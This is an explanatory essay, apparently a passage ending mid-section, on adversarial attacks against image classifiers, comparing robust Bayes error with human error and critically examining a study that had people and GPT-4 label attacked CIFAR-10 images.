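# Human error and irreducible error in adversarial image classification

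## Robust error, Bayes error and human error

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each class from the picture's pixel values and return the class with the highest score. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can still fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example and have spent more than ten years training networks to resist such changes. Failures are now less common, but many remain. Some may be irreducible, meaning that no classifier could avoid them.

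Researchers usually test robustness to attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier's accuracy is the percentage of the 10,000 test images for which its answer matches the label, and its error is the remaining percentage. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the best accuracy on unaltered images at about 100%. Their own network then held the record for accuracy under attack, at 73.71%.

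### Scoring a classifier under attack

An attack needs a limit, because an attacker free to change anything could replace the photograph with a different one. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255 (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel). In the standard test, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, so a value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Papers rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and write this budget as 8/255. It limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A second common test limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5. The two tests are quite different, since a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the second test's limit. The perturbation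 ball of an image is the set of all images an attack can produce from it within the budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Robust error is the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer. Calculating either figure exactly is computationally intractable, even for very small networks, so testers run attacks, which are programs that search the allowed perturbations for one that the classifier gets wrong. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but when an attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and measured robust error is a lower bound.

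Many attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which tries to raise a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct class. PGD computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to raise the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness claims to two faults in this procedure. The first is that the usual version has a fixed step size, which often leaves the search stuck at a poor point. The second is that the gradient of the most common loss, cross-entropy, rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident, so the attack stops making progress and the network looks robust.

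Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- PGD with an automatic step size, using cross-entropy;
- the same search with a loss that stays the same when somebody rescales the network's scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

The attacks run in that order, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of them, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13.

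RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves and record a lower robust accuracy if someone else's attack does better. They exclude classifiers that answer at random, have zero gradients or run an optimization loop for each answer, because such designs tend to hinder the attack without making the classifier much more robust. The benchmark uses budgets that earlier researchers chose on the assumption that the true label would stay the same throughout the ball. AutoAttack scores every answer against the original label, even if the attacked image now shows something else.

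### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The network $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts. The perturbation $\delta$ must lie in the allowed set $S$, which in the standard test contains every change with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

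The inner maximum over $\delta$ is the attacker's task, which is to find the allowed change to a given image that increases the network's loss most. The outer minimum over $\theta$ is the trainer's task, which is to find parameters that make the average of those worst-case losses small. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two. In each round, the trainer uses a few steps of PGD (ten in the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues followed) to produce an attacked version of each training image, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. The next round attacks the updated network. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was 46% accurate against their strongest attack.

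If the minimum were zero, the network would resist every allowed attack. The formula does not guarantee that any network can reach zero. A larger network or more training may lower the value, but the data could impose a lower limit above zero.

### The lowest error any classifier could reach

Statisticians have long had a name for such a floor when nobody is attacking. Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could reach on a given distribution of images and labels. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, writes it as an infimum, the greatest lower bound, over all decision functions:

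$$R^* = \inf_{f}\; \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pictures are clear and the other 100 show an identical grey blur. Of the blurs, 70 come from photographs of cats and 30 from photographs of dogs. A classifier has to give identical pictures the same answer, and its best answer for the blur is "cat", which is wrong 30 times. Even if it classifies every clear picture correctly, it makes 30 mistakes in 1,000, so the Bayes error is 3%. More training cannot reduce this error, because the blurred pictures do not contain the information needed to tell the cats from the dogs.

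Robust Bayes error carries the idea over to attacked images. It is the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach for a given distribution and budget:

$$R^*_{\varepsilon} = \inf_{f}\; \Pr\big[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

This has the same form as the min-max formula, except that it counts mistakes instead of averaging a loss, and it minimizes over every possible classifier, including ones that no neural network could represent. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) formally defines it for two classes under the name adversarial Bayes risk.

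An example with one-pixel images shows how the attacker's budget affects the robust Bayes error. Suppose there are four kinds of image: cats with brightness 50 (45% of all images) and 100 (5%), and dogs with brightness 110 (5%) and 200 (45%). Brightness determines the class, so the Bayes error is zero. If an attacker can shift the brightness by up to 8, the cat at 100 can move to anywhere from 92 to 108 and the dog at 110 to anywhere from 102 to 118. Both can become an image of brightness 105, and whatever a classifier answers there, it is wrong for one of them. The robust Bayes error is therefore at least 5%, and a classifier that answers "cat" up to 108 and "dog" above 108 has a robust error of exactly 5%. With a budget of 4, the two ranges no longer overlap and the robust Bayes error is zero.

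Robust Bayes error can be positive even when ordinary Bayes error is zero. It can never be smaller than ordinary Bayes error, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived lower bounds on robust error for any classifier from the geometry of the classes alone, and contrasted them with earlier results that explained vulnerability to attack by the errors a classifier already makes on ordinary data.

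### People as a stand-in for the best classifier

Both definitions require the full distribution of images and labels, which nobody has for photographs. *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) observes that Bayes error is difficult to compute from training data, especially in high dimension, and that in practice people seldom try and instead ask how well humans do.

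Human error is an old standard for classifiers. Munson, Duda and Hart (1968), in *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, reduced the error on a set of hand-printed characters to 32%, where general statistical methods had failed 42 to 60% of the time. They also estimated the lowest human error rate on the same characters and suggested it as a performance standard. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, ties human error to Bayes error. His example is a speech recognizer that errs on 30% of new clips and 15% of its training clips, when 14% of clips are too noisy for any listener. Of the 30% error, he counts 14 points as unavoidable, 1 point as a shortfall on the training data and 15 points as a failure to generalize. The same subtraction, with attacked images in place of noisy clips, would give the headroom in robust accuracy, which is the robust error that a better classifier could still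 remove.

For ordinary images, a person is one possible classifier, so human error cannot be lower than the Bayes error if both are measured on the same images and labels. How much higher it is depends on the person. The lesson *Understanding human level performance*, from Ng's online course, gives a medical example in which the error is 1% for a typical doctor, 0.7% for an experienced one and 0.5% for a team, so the team's error is the closest estimate of the Bayes error. Measured human error also depends on the test procedure. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) found that people misread 2.37% of a standard set of handwritten digits. Two earlier studies had reported 2.5% and 1.51%, and the paper attributes the higher figure to four wrongly labelled digits and the lower one to a flaw in the experiment. Ng has also warned, in a letter in The Batch's *Bias In Surprising Places,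 Retail Models Adjust to Covid, Faster Transformers* issue, that a poor human score may be a sign of inconsistent labels that need to be improved.

Human error is an even more tempting stand-in for Bayes error when the images have been attacked. Robust Bayes error is even harder to compute, and the attack budget is itself justified by human perception, since Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. If a person looks at an attacked photograph of a horse and sees no horse, the assumption that allowed changes don't alter what people see has failed for that image, and it seems unfair to mark the network wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues followed this reasoning and estimated that people would label about 90% of the attacked test images correctly.

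### Three errors that are easy to merge

The Bayes error on unattacked CIFAR-10 images is close to zero, because it cannot exceed the error of any actual classifier and the best classifiers now make almost no mistakes on these images. It can therefore account for hardly any of the robust error.

Robust Bayes error depends on the images, the labels and the perturbation budget, not on any particular network. Its definition assumes that the attacker sees each candidate classifier and picks the worst perturbation for it.

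Researchers usually measure human error on attacked images by showing people images that were designed to fool one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures measure how visible the correct class remains in such images, not how well people would do if an attack targeted them directly.

In the one-pixel world, human error can be below or above the robust Bayes error depending on the attack, even when the network, the person and the budget stay the same. Take the network that answers "cat" up to 108 and a person who answers "cat" up to 105. An attack that seeks the smallest successful change moves the dog from 110 to 108, where the network answers "cat" but the person still answers "dog". The human error is zero, below the robust Bayes error of 5%. An attack that uses its whole budget moves the same dog to 102, where both answer "cat". It also moves the cat from 100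 to 108, where the network still answers "cat" but the person answers "dog". The human error is then 10%.

A count of human failures can still answer the narrower question of how many of a strong classifier's robust errors are on images that people cannot label either. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. In some of these, the labelled object is still easy to see, and a better classifier could be expected to recognize it. In others, the attack has blurred the object beyond recognition or replaced it with a different one.

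## How people's errors on attacked images were measured

Bartoldson and colleagues, who built this network at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in the United States, labelled all 2,629 images by hand. Their projections suggested that no amount of training would bring robust accuracy to 100%, and they wanted to know whether the images themselves were the reason. In their paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, they estimated that an average person would label 90.46% of the attacked test images correctly, and they judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the class on their label. Both numbers depend on how the team collected and counted the answers.

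### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 pairs of images

Three members of the research group labelled two versions of each test image, the clean original and the attacked version. The fourth rater was GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, in a version that accepts images. It labelled only the attacked versions.

The three people used a web page that held 100 pairs at a time. They worked at home or in the office over several days, whenever it suited them. For each pair, they saw the attacked version first, picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. Then they did the same for the clean version. The page kept a running score of how many attacked and clean images the person had labelled correctly and how often the person and the network had given the same answer. Each person gave 5,258 answers in total.

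People had so much time to look at the images that their mistakes can't have been due to haste. Bartoldson and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments, in which images made to attack networks without adversarial training fooled people only if they had to answer quickly.

These three people also knew more than an ordinary viewer would. They were already familiar with CIFAR-10, so the team gave them little training, and they knew from the web page's heading that the images were perturbed. Someone who knows this can reason about the attack. For example, they might guess that a picture of a slightly odd dog started as a horse. The running score may have helped too, because over more than 2,000 pairs a person could learn which kinds of dog-like images tended to have started as something else. Both effects would raise the scores above those of a viewer who simply reports what the picture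 shows. Fatigue may have lowered them, and the study had no control group to show which effect was larger.

The team gave GPT-4 a prompt that listed the ten classes, let it reason first, and then asked for a class and a confidence level. This prompt did not mention attacks. On some of the images, the team also tried a longer prompt that said the images might have been attacked and explained how an attack could change the way objects look. Accuracy rose by only about 5%. The team kept the shorter prompt, partly because the longer one contained details that the people had not explicitly been given.

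### From 1,675 correct answers to 90.46%

The figure of 90.46% refers to the whole test set of 10,000 images, although people looked at only 2,629 of them. The team got from one to the other with a simple sum:

$$\text{human accuracy} = \frac{7{,}371 + c}{10{,}000}$$

Here $c$ is the number of the 2,629 attacked images that the average person labelled correctly, and 7,371 is the number of test images that the network classified correctly under attack. An accuracy of 90.46% means that $c$ was about 1,675. The average person was therefore right on 63.7% of the images that the network misclassified and wrong on the other 954, or 9.5% of the test set. GPT-4 was right on 1,160 of the 2,629 (44.12%), which gives it an overall accuracy of 85.31% by the same formula.

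The sum treats all 7,371 images that the network got right as correct for people too, although nobody in the study looked at them. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound on average human performance. People would probably get some of these images wrong, because they make mistakes even on clean CIFAR-10 images, and a perturbation that fails to fool the network may still make a picture harder for a person to read. If people erred on 1% of the 7,371, the estimate would fall by 0.74 percentage points, to 89.7%, and a 5% error rate would lower it to 86.8%.

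Checking this assumption would not take much work. Suppose a few people labelled a random sample of 500 of the 7,371 images, after an attack had altered each one as effectively as it could, and got 2% wrong. The sampling error would be about 1.2 points either way, which would change the final estimate by less than one point.

The sum also makes the estimate rather insensitive to who took part. If the average person had been right on 58.7% of the 2,629 images instead of 63.7%, the overall figure would still have been 89.1%. Even someone who got them all wrong would have scored 73.71%, the same as the network. A different group of three people would therefore probably also have scored near 90%, but a good part of that agreement would come from the 7,371 images counted as correct for everyone.

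The measured human error rate is an upper estimate for an average person, and a group might do better by pooling their answers. The attack targeted neither people nor GPT-4, so the team warns against concluding from GPT-4's score of 44.12% that it is more robust than the network. The network scores zero only because the team selected images it misclassified. GPT-4's score is even weaker evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

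The abstract's claim that human performance "plateaus near 90%" is too strong for this experiment. The team measured people's accuracy only once, on attacks against one network with one perturbation budget, and a single measurement can't show a plateau. The team's scaling curves do level off, at what happens to be about the same value.

### Which images count as invalid

An average error of 9.5% does not identify the images that have lost their class, because different people may fail on different images. The team could have counted the images that nobody labelled correctly, but it didn't want a lucky guess to rescue a picture that no longer showed its class. It therefore treated an image as valid if it met either of two conditions:

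- at least two of the four raters gave the original label;
- one person gave the original label with high confidence.

Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 met at least one condition and the other 727 were invalid. A correct answer from GPT-4 alone was not enough to make an image valid, regardless of the model's confidence.

| | Images | Share of the network's 2,629 errors | Share of the 10,000 test images |
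|---|---|---|---|
| Average person wrong | 954 | 36.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 wrong | 1,469 | 55.9% | 14.7% |
| Invalid under the rule | 727 | 27.7% | 7.3% |

The first and last rows estimate different things. Suppose that one person recognizes a frog with high confidence and the other two people see a bird. The image is valid, so it adds nothing to the 727, but two of the three people were wrong, so it adds two thirds of an error to the average person's 954. The team also calculated people's accuracy without the invalid images, which implies that about 626 of the 954 errors were on invalid images and about 328 were on valid ones. About a third of the average person's errors were therefore on images in which the original class was still visible, according to the team's rule.

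Bartoldson and colleagues nevertheless write in several places that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images, and LLNL repeats this in its article about the study. That figure is the average person's error, rounded up. The rule for individual images gives 7.3%. The lower number seems more relevant to irreducible error, because an image that one person can reliably recognize must still contain some information about its class.

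The team divided the 727 invalid images into two kinds. About 284 of them (39%, or 2.8% of the test set) are deceptive, meaning that the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. The remaining 443 or so (4.4% of the test set) are ambiguous, meaning that they show no object clearly. The paper's deceptive examples include a horse and a deer that now look like dogs, and a cat that now looks like a bird. The clean versions show the original animals much more clearly. In the ambiguous examples, people found the objects warped or could not make them out at all.

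The deceptive images are hard to explain as coincidence. If three people chose at random from the ten classes, at least two of them would match the network's answer only about 3% of the time. However, the definition doesn't require the people to have been confident, so it includes pictures that don't clearly show one class. For example, a picture originally labeled "horse" might look halfway between a horse and a dog, so that each rater hesitates between the two, while the network classifies it as "dog". If the picture fails the validity rule, at most one of the four raters said "horse", so at least two of the three people must have said "dog". The picture then counts as deceptive, although an ordinary observer would call it ambiguous. Conversely, a picture that everyone takes for a deer counts as ambiguous if the network classified it as a bird. The 39% is therefore only a rough guide to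 how often an attack produces a convincing picture of another class.

### How often a lucky guess makes an image valid

The validity rule is supposed to stop lucky guesses from making an image valid. How well it does this depends on how many classes the raters are choosing between. If each of the four has a probability $p$ of guessing the original label, and they guess independently, the probability that at least two are right is

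$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3$$

The second term is the probability that no rater is right, and the third is the probability that exactly one rater is. If a picture shows nothing recognizable, each rater guesses among ten classes, so $p$ is 0.1 and the result is about 5%. For the picture halfway between a horse and a dog, $p$ is 0.5 and the result is about 69%.

These figures assume that everyone marks their guesses as low confidence. If people mark them as high confidence, one correct answer from any of the three is enough, and the probability rises to $1-(1-p)^3$.

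| Classes that each rater is choosing between | Image passes if all guesses have low confidence | Image passes if the people's guesses have high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 5% | 27% |
| Three | 41% | 70% |
| Two | 69% | 88% |

The last column is more plausible than it may look, because "high confidence" covers everything from certainty to a fair guess. The instructions told people to choose low confidence if the label was "very hard to deduce" and high confidence otherwise. The team justifies this condition by noting that people who reported high confidence were usually right. But that is an average over all the images, and it may not hold for those that an attack has moved partway toward another class.

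The rule therefore works well for pictures with nothing recognizable left in them, but it passes most pictures that could equally well be either of two things. If 300 of the 2,629 images were ambiguous in this way, about 206 would count as valid and only 94 as invalid. The rule rejects valid pictures much less often. If each rater has an 80% chance of recognizing a picture, fewer than 3% of those pictures would fail. Considering only these errors, the count of 727 invalid images is more likely to be too low than too high.

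The results contain some evidence that people were not guessing blindly on the invalid images. The average person labelled about 101 of the 727 correctly. Two correct answers would have made an image valid, so each invalid image had at most one, and about 300 of them (42%) had exactly one. Among images that fail the rule, random guessing would produce one correct answer on 23% if people guessed among ten classes, and on 60% if they guessed between two. People could therefore still narrow down the original class in at least some of the invalid images. This partial information does not make the images valid, but a classifier that used it well could be right more often than chance.

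### Damage from the attack and ordinary difficulty

Some of the 954 errors were not caused by the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, some are hard to recognize even when clean, and a few are mislabeled. The 2,629 images are also likely to be harder than average, since a strong network failed on all of them. The clean versions let us separate this ordinary difficulty from the attack's effect.

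Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was "25% lower" on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and that each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. They do not specify whether they mean percentage points or a proportion of the clean accuracy. Percentage points seem more likely, since they are comparing two percentages.

| | If 25% means percentage points | If 25% means a proportion |
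|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the clean versions | 88.7% | 85.0% |
| Errors on the clean versions | 297 | 396 |
| Errors added by the attack | 657 | 558 |
| Added errors as a share of the test set | 6.6% | 5.6% |

On either reading, the attack accounts for roughly 6 of the 9.5 percentage points of error, and people would have made the other 3 or 4 points of error anyway. Anyone who treats 90.46% as a ceiling caused by attacks is therefore wrongly attributing about a third of the error to them.

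The subtraction gives a net figure, so a person who misread a clean image but happened to guess its attacked version correctly would cancel out one case where the attack caused an error. The order of viewing may also have affected the results. People saw each clean image straight after its attacked version, so they may have found the clean image easier because they had already seen the scene, or they may have stuck with a wrong first impression.

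The same problem affects the 727 invalid images, because the team applied its rule only to the attacked versions. A photograph that nobody could recognize even before the attack would fail the rule, and so would one with the wrong label. Applying a similar rule to people's answers on the clean versions would identify these photographs. The images that passed when clean but failed when attacked would be the ones the attack made invalid, and there can be at most 727 of them.

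### Images that the network got wrong before the attack

The Livermore network is 93.68% accurate on clean images, so it misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 before any attack. AutoAttack automatically counts these as failures when measuring robust accuracy, and the study's 2,629 images include all 632.

Croce and Hein define an adversarial example only for an image that the classifier originally gets right, and the AutoAttack program applies the same rule. It first runs the network on the clean images, sets aside those that the network gets wrong, and attacks the rest. It then returns a copy of the test set in which only the successfully attacked images have been replaced. The 632 images therefore come back unchanged.

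If the Livermore team used these returned images, the "attacked" and clean versions were the same picture in 24% of the pairs. The team may have handled them differently. Its paper describes all 2,629 as images that AutoAttack created to trick the network, which would not be true of the 632 under the standard procedure, but the wording may just be loose.

If the 632 images were indeed unchanged and people did equally well both times they saw them, the whole drop in accuracy came from the other 1,997 images. People's accuracy on those would have dropped by about 33 percentage points (or 28, on the other reading of "25% lower"), so the attack would have affected people more than the average suggests. Some of the 727 invalid images might also be ordinary test photographs that were hard to recognize from the start.

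The estimate of 90.46% would then be too high for people's accuracy when every image has been attacked. If the 632 images had also been perturbed, and people's accuracy on them had dropped by the same 33 points, people would have made about 208 more mistakes and the estimate would have been 88.4%. With a drop of 28 points, it would have been 88.7%. These figures are only an illustration, because an attacker has little reason to change an image that the network already gets wrong, and nobody knows how much doing so would lower people's accuracy.

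AutoAttack runs four attacks in order and keeps the picture from the first one that succeeds, so the order also determined which attacked version people saw. The first to succeed is usually PGD with cross-entropy. On the most robust network that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, this attack alone reduced accuracy from 89.69% to 61.74%, and all four together reduced it to 59.53%, so it found about 93% of the successful perturbations. If the Livermore network behaved similarly, the human results mostly describe the pictures that a single attack produced. Each perturbation ball contains a huge number of other pictures, some of which would be easier for people to recognize and some harder.

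### Other people and other datasets

The authors name the small number of participants as a limitation. To widen the pool, they put some of the attacked images into an online test, the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*. Visitors label 25 images, first in the attacked version and then in the clean one. The page highlights the correct label after each clean image and adds the visitor's score to a public average. The authors ask visitors to take the quiz only once and to count moose as deer. The written instructions in the original study did not mention moose, and without that guidance a person could easily mislabel one even in a clean image.

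Quiz scores can show whether people outside the research group make similar mistakes, but they cannot simply replace the 63.7% in the sum for the whole test set. The 25 images would have to be a random sample of the 2,629 for that. Even with a random sample, the choice of images alone could shift the result by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and the overall estimate by about 2.5 points, no matter how many visitors took part. Visitors also know about the attacks, because the introduction shows them a horse that a perturbation has turned into a dog.

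Google DeepMind (2024) reported related experiments in which attacked images biased people towards the machine's wrong answer, but people still saw the original class clearly. The Livermore study, by contrast, found that the original class had disappeared from hundreds of images. The two results need not conflict, because they come from different images and attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. If that is right, human error on attacked images could grow as networks improve, and the 90.46% figure would be a better measure of this network's attacks than of people.

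The team also cites evidence that attacks produce invalid images on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, but does not establish how much these images affect scores there or on any other benchmark. CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images contain little detail, so an attack may need to change less of them to make an object unrecognizable. The 7.3% and 9.5% figures are therefore for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and the study provides no basis for applying them to larger images.

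## How a small perturbation can change or erase what an image shows

The standard CIFAR-10 attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, which is about 3% of the range from black to white. Changes this small usually don't turn a horse into a dog. Adding 8 to some values and subtracting 8 from others at random makes the picture slightly grainy, but it still shows a horse. An attacker instead uses a network to choose the changes, and their effect on what people see depends on which network it is and on how the changes line up with the picture.

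### What eight levels can do in a small picture

The perturbation's ℓ2 length is also small, at most 1.74, compared with about 55.4 between an all-black CIFAR-10 image and an all-white one. But ℓ2 length is a poor measure of how much a perturbation changes what people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch and two perturbations of it, both with an ℓ2 length of 19. One is random and imperceptible, while the other replaces the bird with a pineapple.

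Random changes have little effect because they mostly cancel out. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, random changes of +8 or −8 typically shift the average brightness by less than one level. An attack can instead raise every pixel in one patch by 8 and lower every pixel in the next by 8, which changes the contrast between them by 16 levels.

Suppose a horse's muzzle is 12 levels brighter than the grass behind it. The attack can shift this difference by 16 levels, making the muzzle 4 levels darker than the grass and leaving only a faint edge with its contrast reversed. The same shift can draw a faint edge on a plain surface. A muzzle that started 60 levels brighter than the grass would still be 44 levels brighter after the attack, and would look much as it did before.

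Faint edges matter more when a picture has few pixels. A horse's head that takes up 6 by 6 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image would take up 42 by 42 in a 224-by-224 photograph, a common size for ImageNet networks. At that size, a viewer could also recognize the horse by its eye, mane or coat texture. These details shrink to a pixel or two in the CIFAR-10 image, so a viewer may have to tell a horse from a dog by a few weak edges. None of the experiments described below varied resolution alone, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

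### Why the choice of network matters

Attacks on ordinary networks mostly look like noise, while attacks on robust networks tend to alter things that people can recognize. A pair of definitions helps to explain this. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, take them from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. Consider two classes, with the label $y=+1$ for dogs and $y=-1$ for horses. A feature $f$ is any number that one can compute from an image, shifted so that its average over all images is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

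$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]>0$$

It is robust if that remains true after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose a feature adds half of the pixel values, subtracts the other half in a fixed pattern, and divides the result by the number of values. If it averages +1 level for dogs and −1 for horses, it is useful for telling them apart. But an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can shift the feature by up to 8 in either direction, so the average for attacked dogs can fall to −7. A second feature, with a different pattern, averages +30 for dogs and −30 for horses. The same attack can only lower the average for dogs to +22, so this feature is both useful and robust.

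An ordinary network learns both features because each improves its accuracy. If it gives the faint feature enough weight, an attacker can change its answer by adding 8 to some pixel values and subtracting 8 from others, following the faint pattern. People don't use that pattern, so they see a dog with some noise on it.

In adversarial training, the attack reverses the faint pattern in the dog images before the network trains on them, so a network that relies on that pattern does badly. This pushes the network towards features that survive the attack, which must differ between the classes by more than the perturbation budget over many pixels. In photographs, the obvious candidates are outlines, shading, coarse texture and the colour of large areas, all of which people also use.

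The gradient of such a network points to changes in the outlines and the shading, because no faint pattern is left for an attacker to reverse. A perturbation that follows the gradient therefore weakens the evidence for a horse that a person would also have used, or adds some evidence for a dog. The feature's value of 30 is an average. In most images, the feature is too strong for a change of 8 levels to reverse, so the picture can stay recognizable. In a few, it may be only 5, and the same budget can take it to −3 and make the picture unrecognizable.

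Real networks combine their features in much more complicated ways than this, but the account can be tested. If it is right, attacks on robust networks should change what people see far more than attacks on ordinary networks with the same budget. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that people and networks rely on overlapping ranges of spatial frequency, which means that both use some detail at the same scale.

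### Attacks on ordinary networks

To find any effect on people, researchers at first had to show them the images very briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. Viewers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, four times the standard limit for CIFAR-10. The team designed them to fool ten networks at once, each preceded by a filter that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

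To test whether the perturbations lowered accuracy simply by making the pictures harder to see, the team created control images by turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the attacked images than on the controls. In another test, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, a viewer might see an airplane that the team had perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the class that the attack had aimed for more often than chance would predict, which loss of image quality alone can't explain.

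Elsayed and colleagues state that the perturbations generally did not change the class for a viewer with unlimited time. They also report, from informal inspection, that the attacks seemed to break up the edges of objects, strengthen other edges, alter texture, and exploit dark regions, where a small change is easier to see. One would expect such visible changes from an attack on a robust network, but the ten networks were ordinary. A possible reason is that faint patterns differ from one network to the next, so a perturbation that must fool all ten has to rely more on features they share. In their example of a cat perturbed towards "dog", the picture looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks.

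In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment, with the same number of people in each group. They found that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, people were wrong on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from perturbations that simply cover important parts of the picture.

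To avoid that problem, they used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels, and asked a different question. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the attack had pushed the two versions towards different classes, neither of which the photograph showed. For example, one version of an omelette might be pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked which version looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck. The same pair appeared with both questions, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not produce the right answer to each.

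The 389 people in this experiment chose the answer the attack favored about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was measurable even with a perturbation of 2 levels, where people followed the attack 52% of the time. A network that the attack had not targeted followed it 85.3% of the time.

A bias of this kind is much weaker than a change of class. People made relatively few errors when the team showed them single attacked images and asked them to name the object, even at 16 levels, which is twice the standard CIFAR-10 budget. The photographs were also larger than CIFAR-10 images. People could detect some evidence for the wrong class in the perturbations when the question forced them to, but the evidence for the right class was much stronger.

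The same study gives some support to the idea that edges carry this evidence. The team compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods, with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. People preferred the self-attention network's images as examples of the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations also contained more edges. Across individual trials, though, the correlation between edge strength and people's choices was 0.16, so edges can account for only a small part of the preference.

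Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined earlier reports of agreement between people and ordinary networks and found the agreement weak and highly variable. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people picked whichever of the few available answers matched a superficial property such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and similar factors, agreement dropped to near chance. Their criticism applies less to the experiments with two versions of one photograph, but it is a good reason to ask what other answers people could have given.

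### Attacks on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the prediction directly. They perturbed the same photographs using four versions of one network design, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Across the whole study, 119 people recruited online saw 224-by-224-pixel images for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine classes, including dog, bird, fish and insect.

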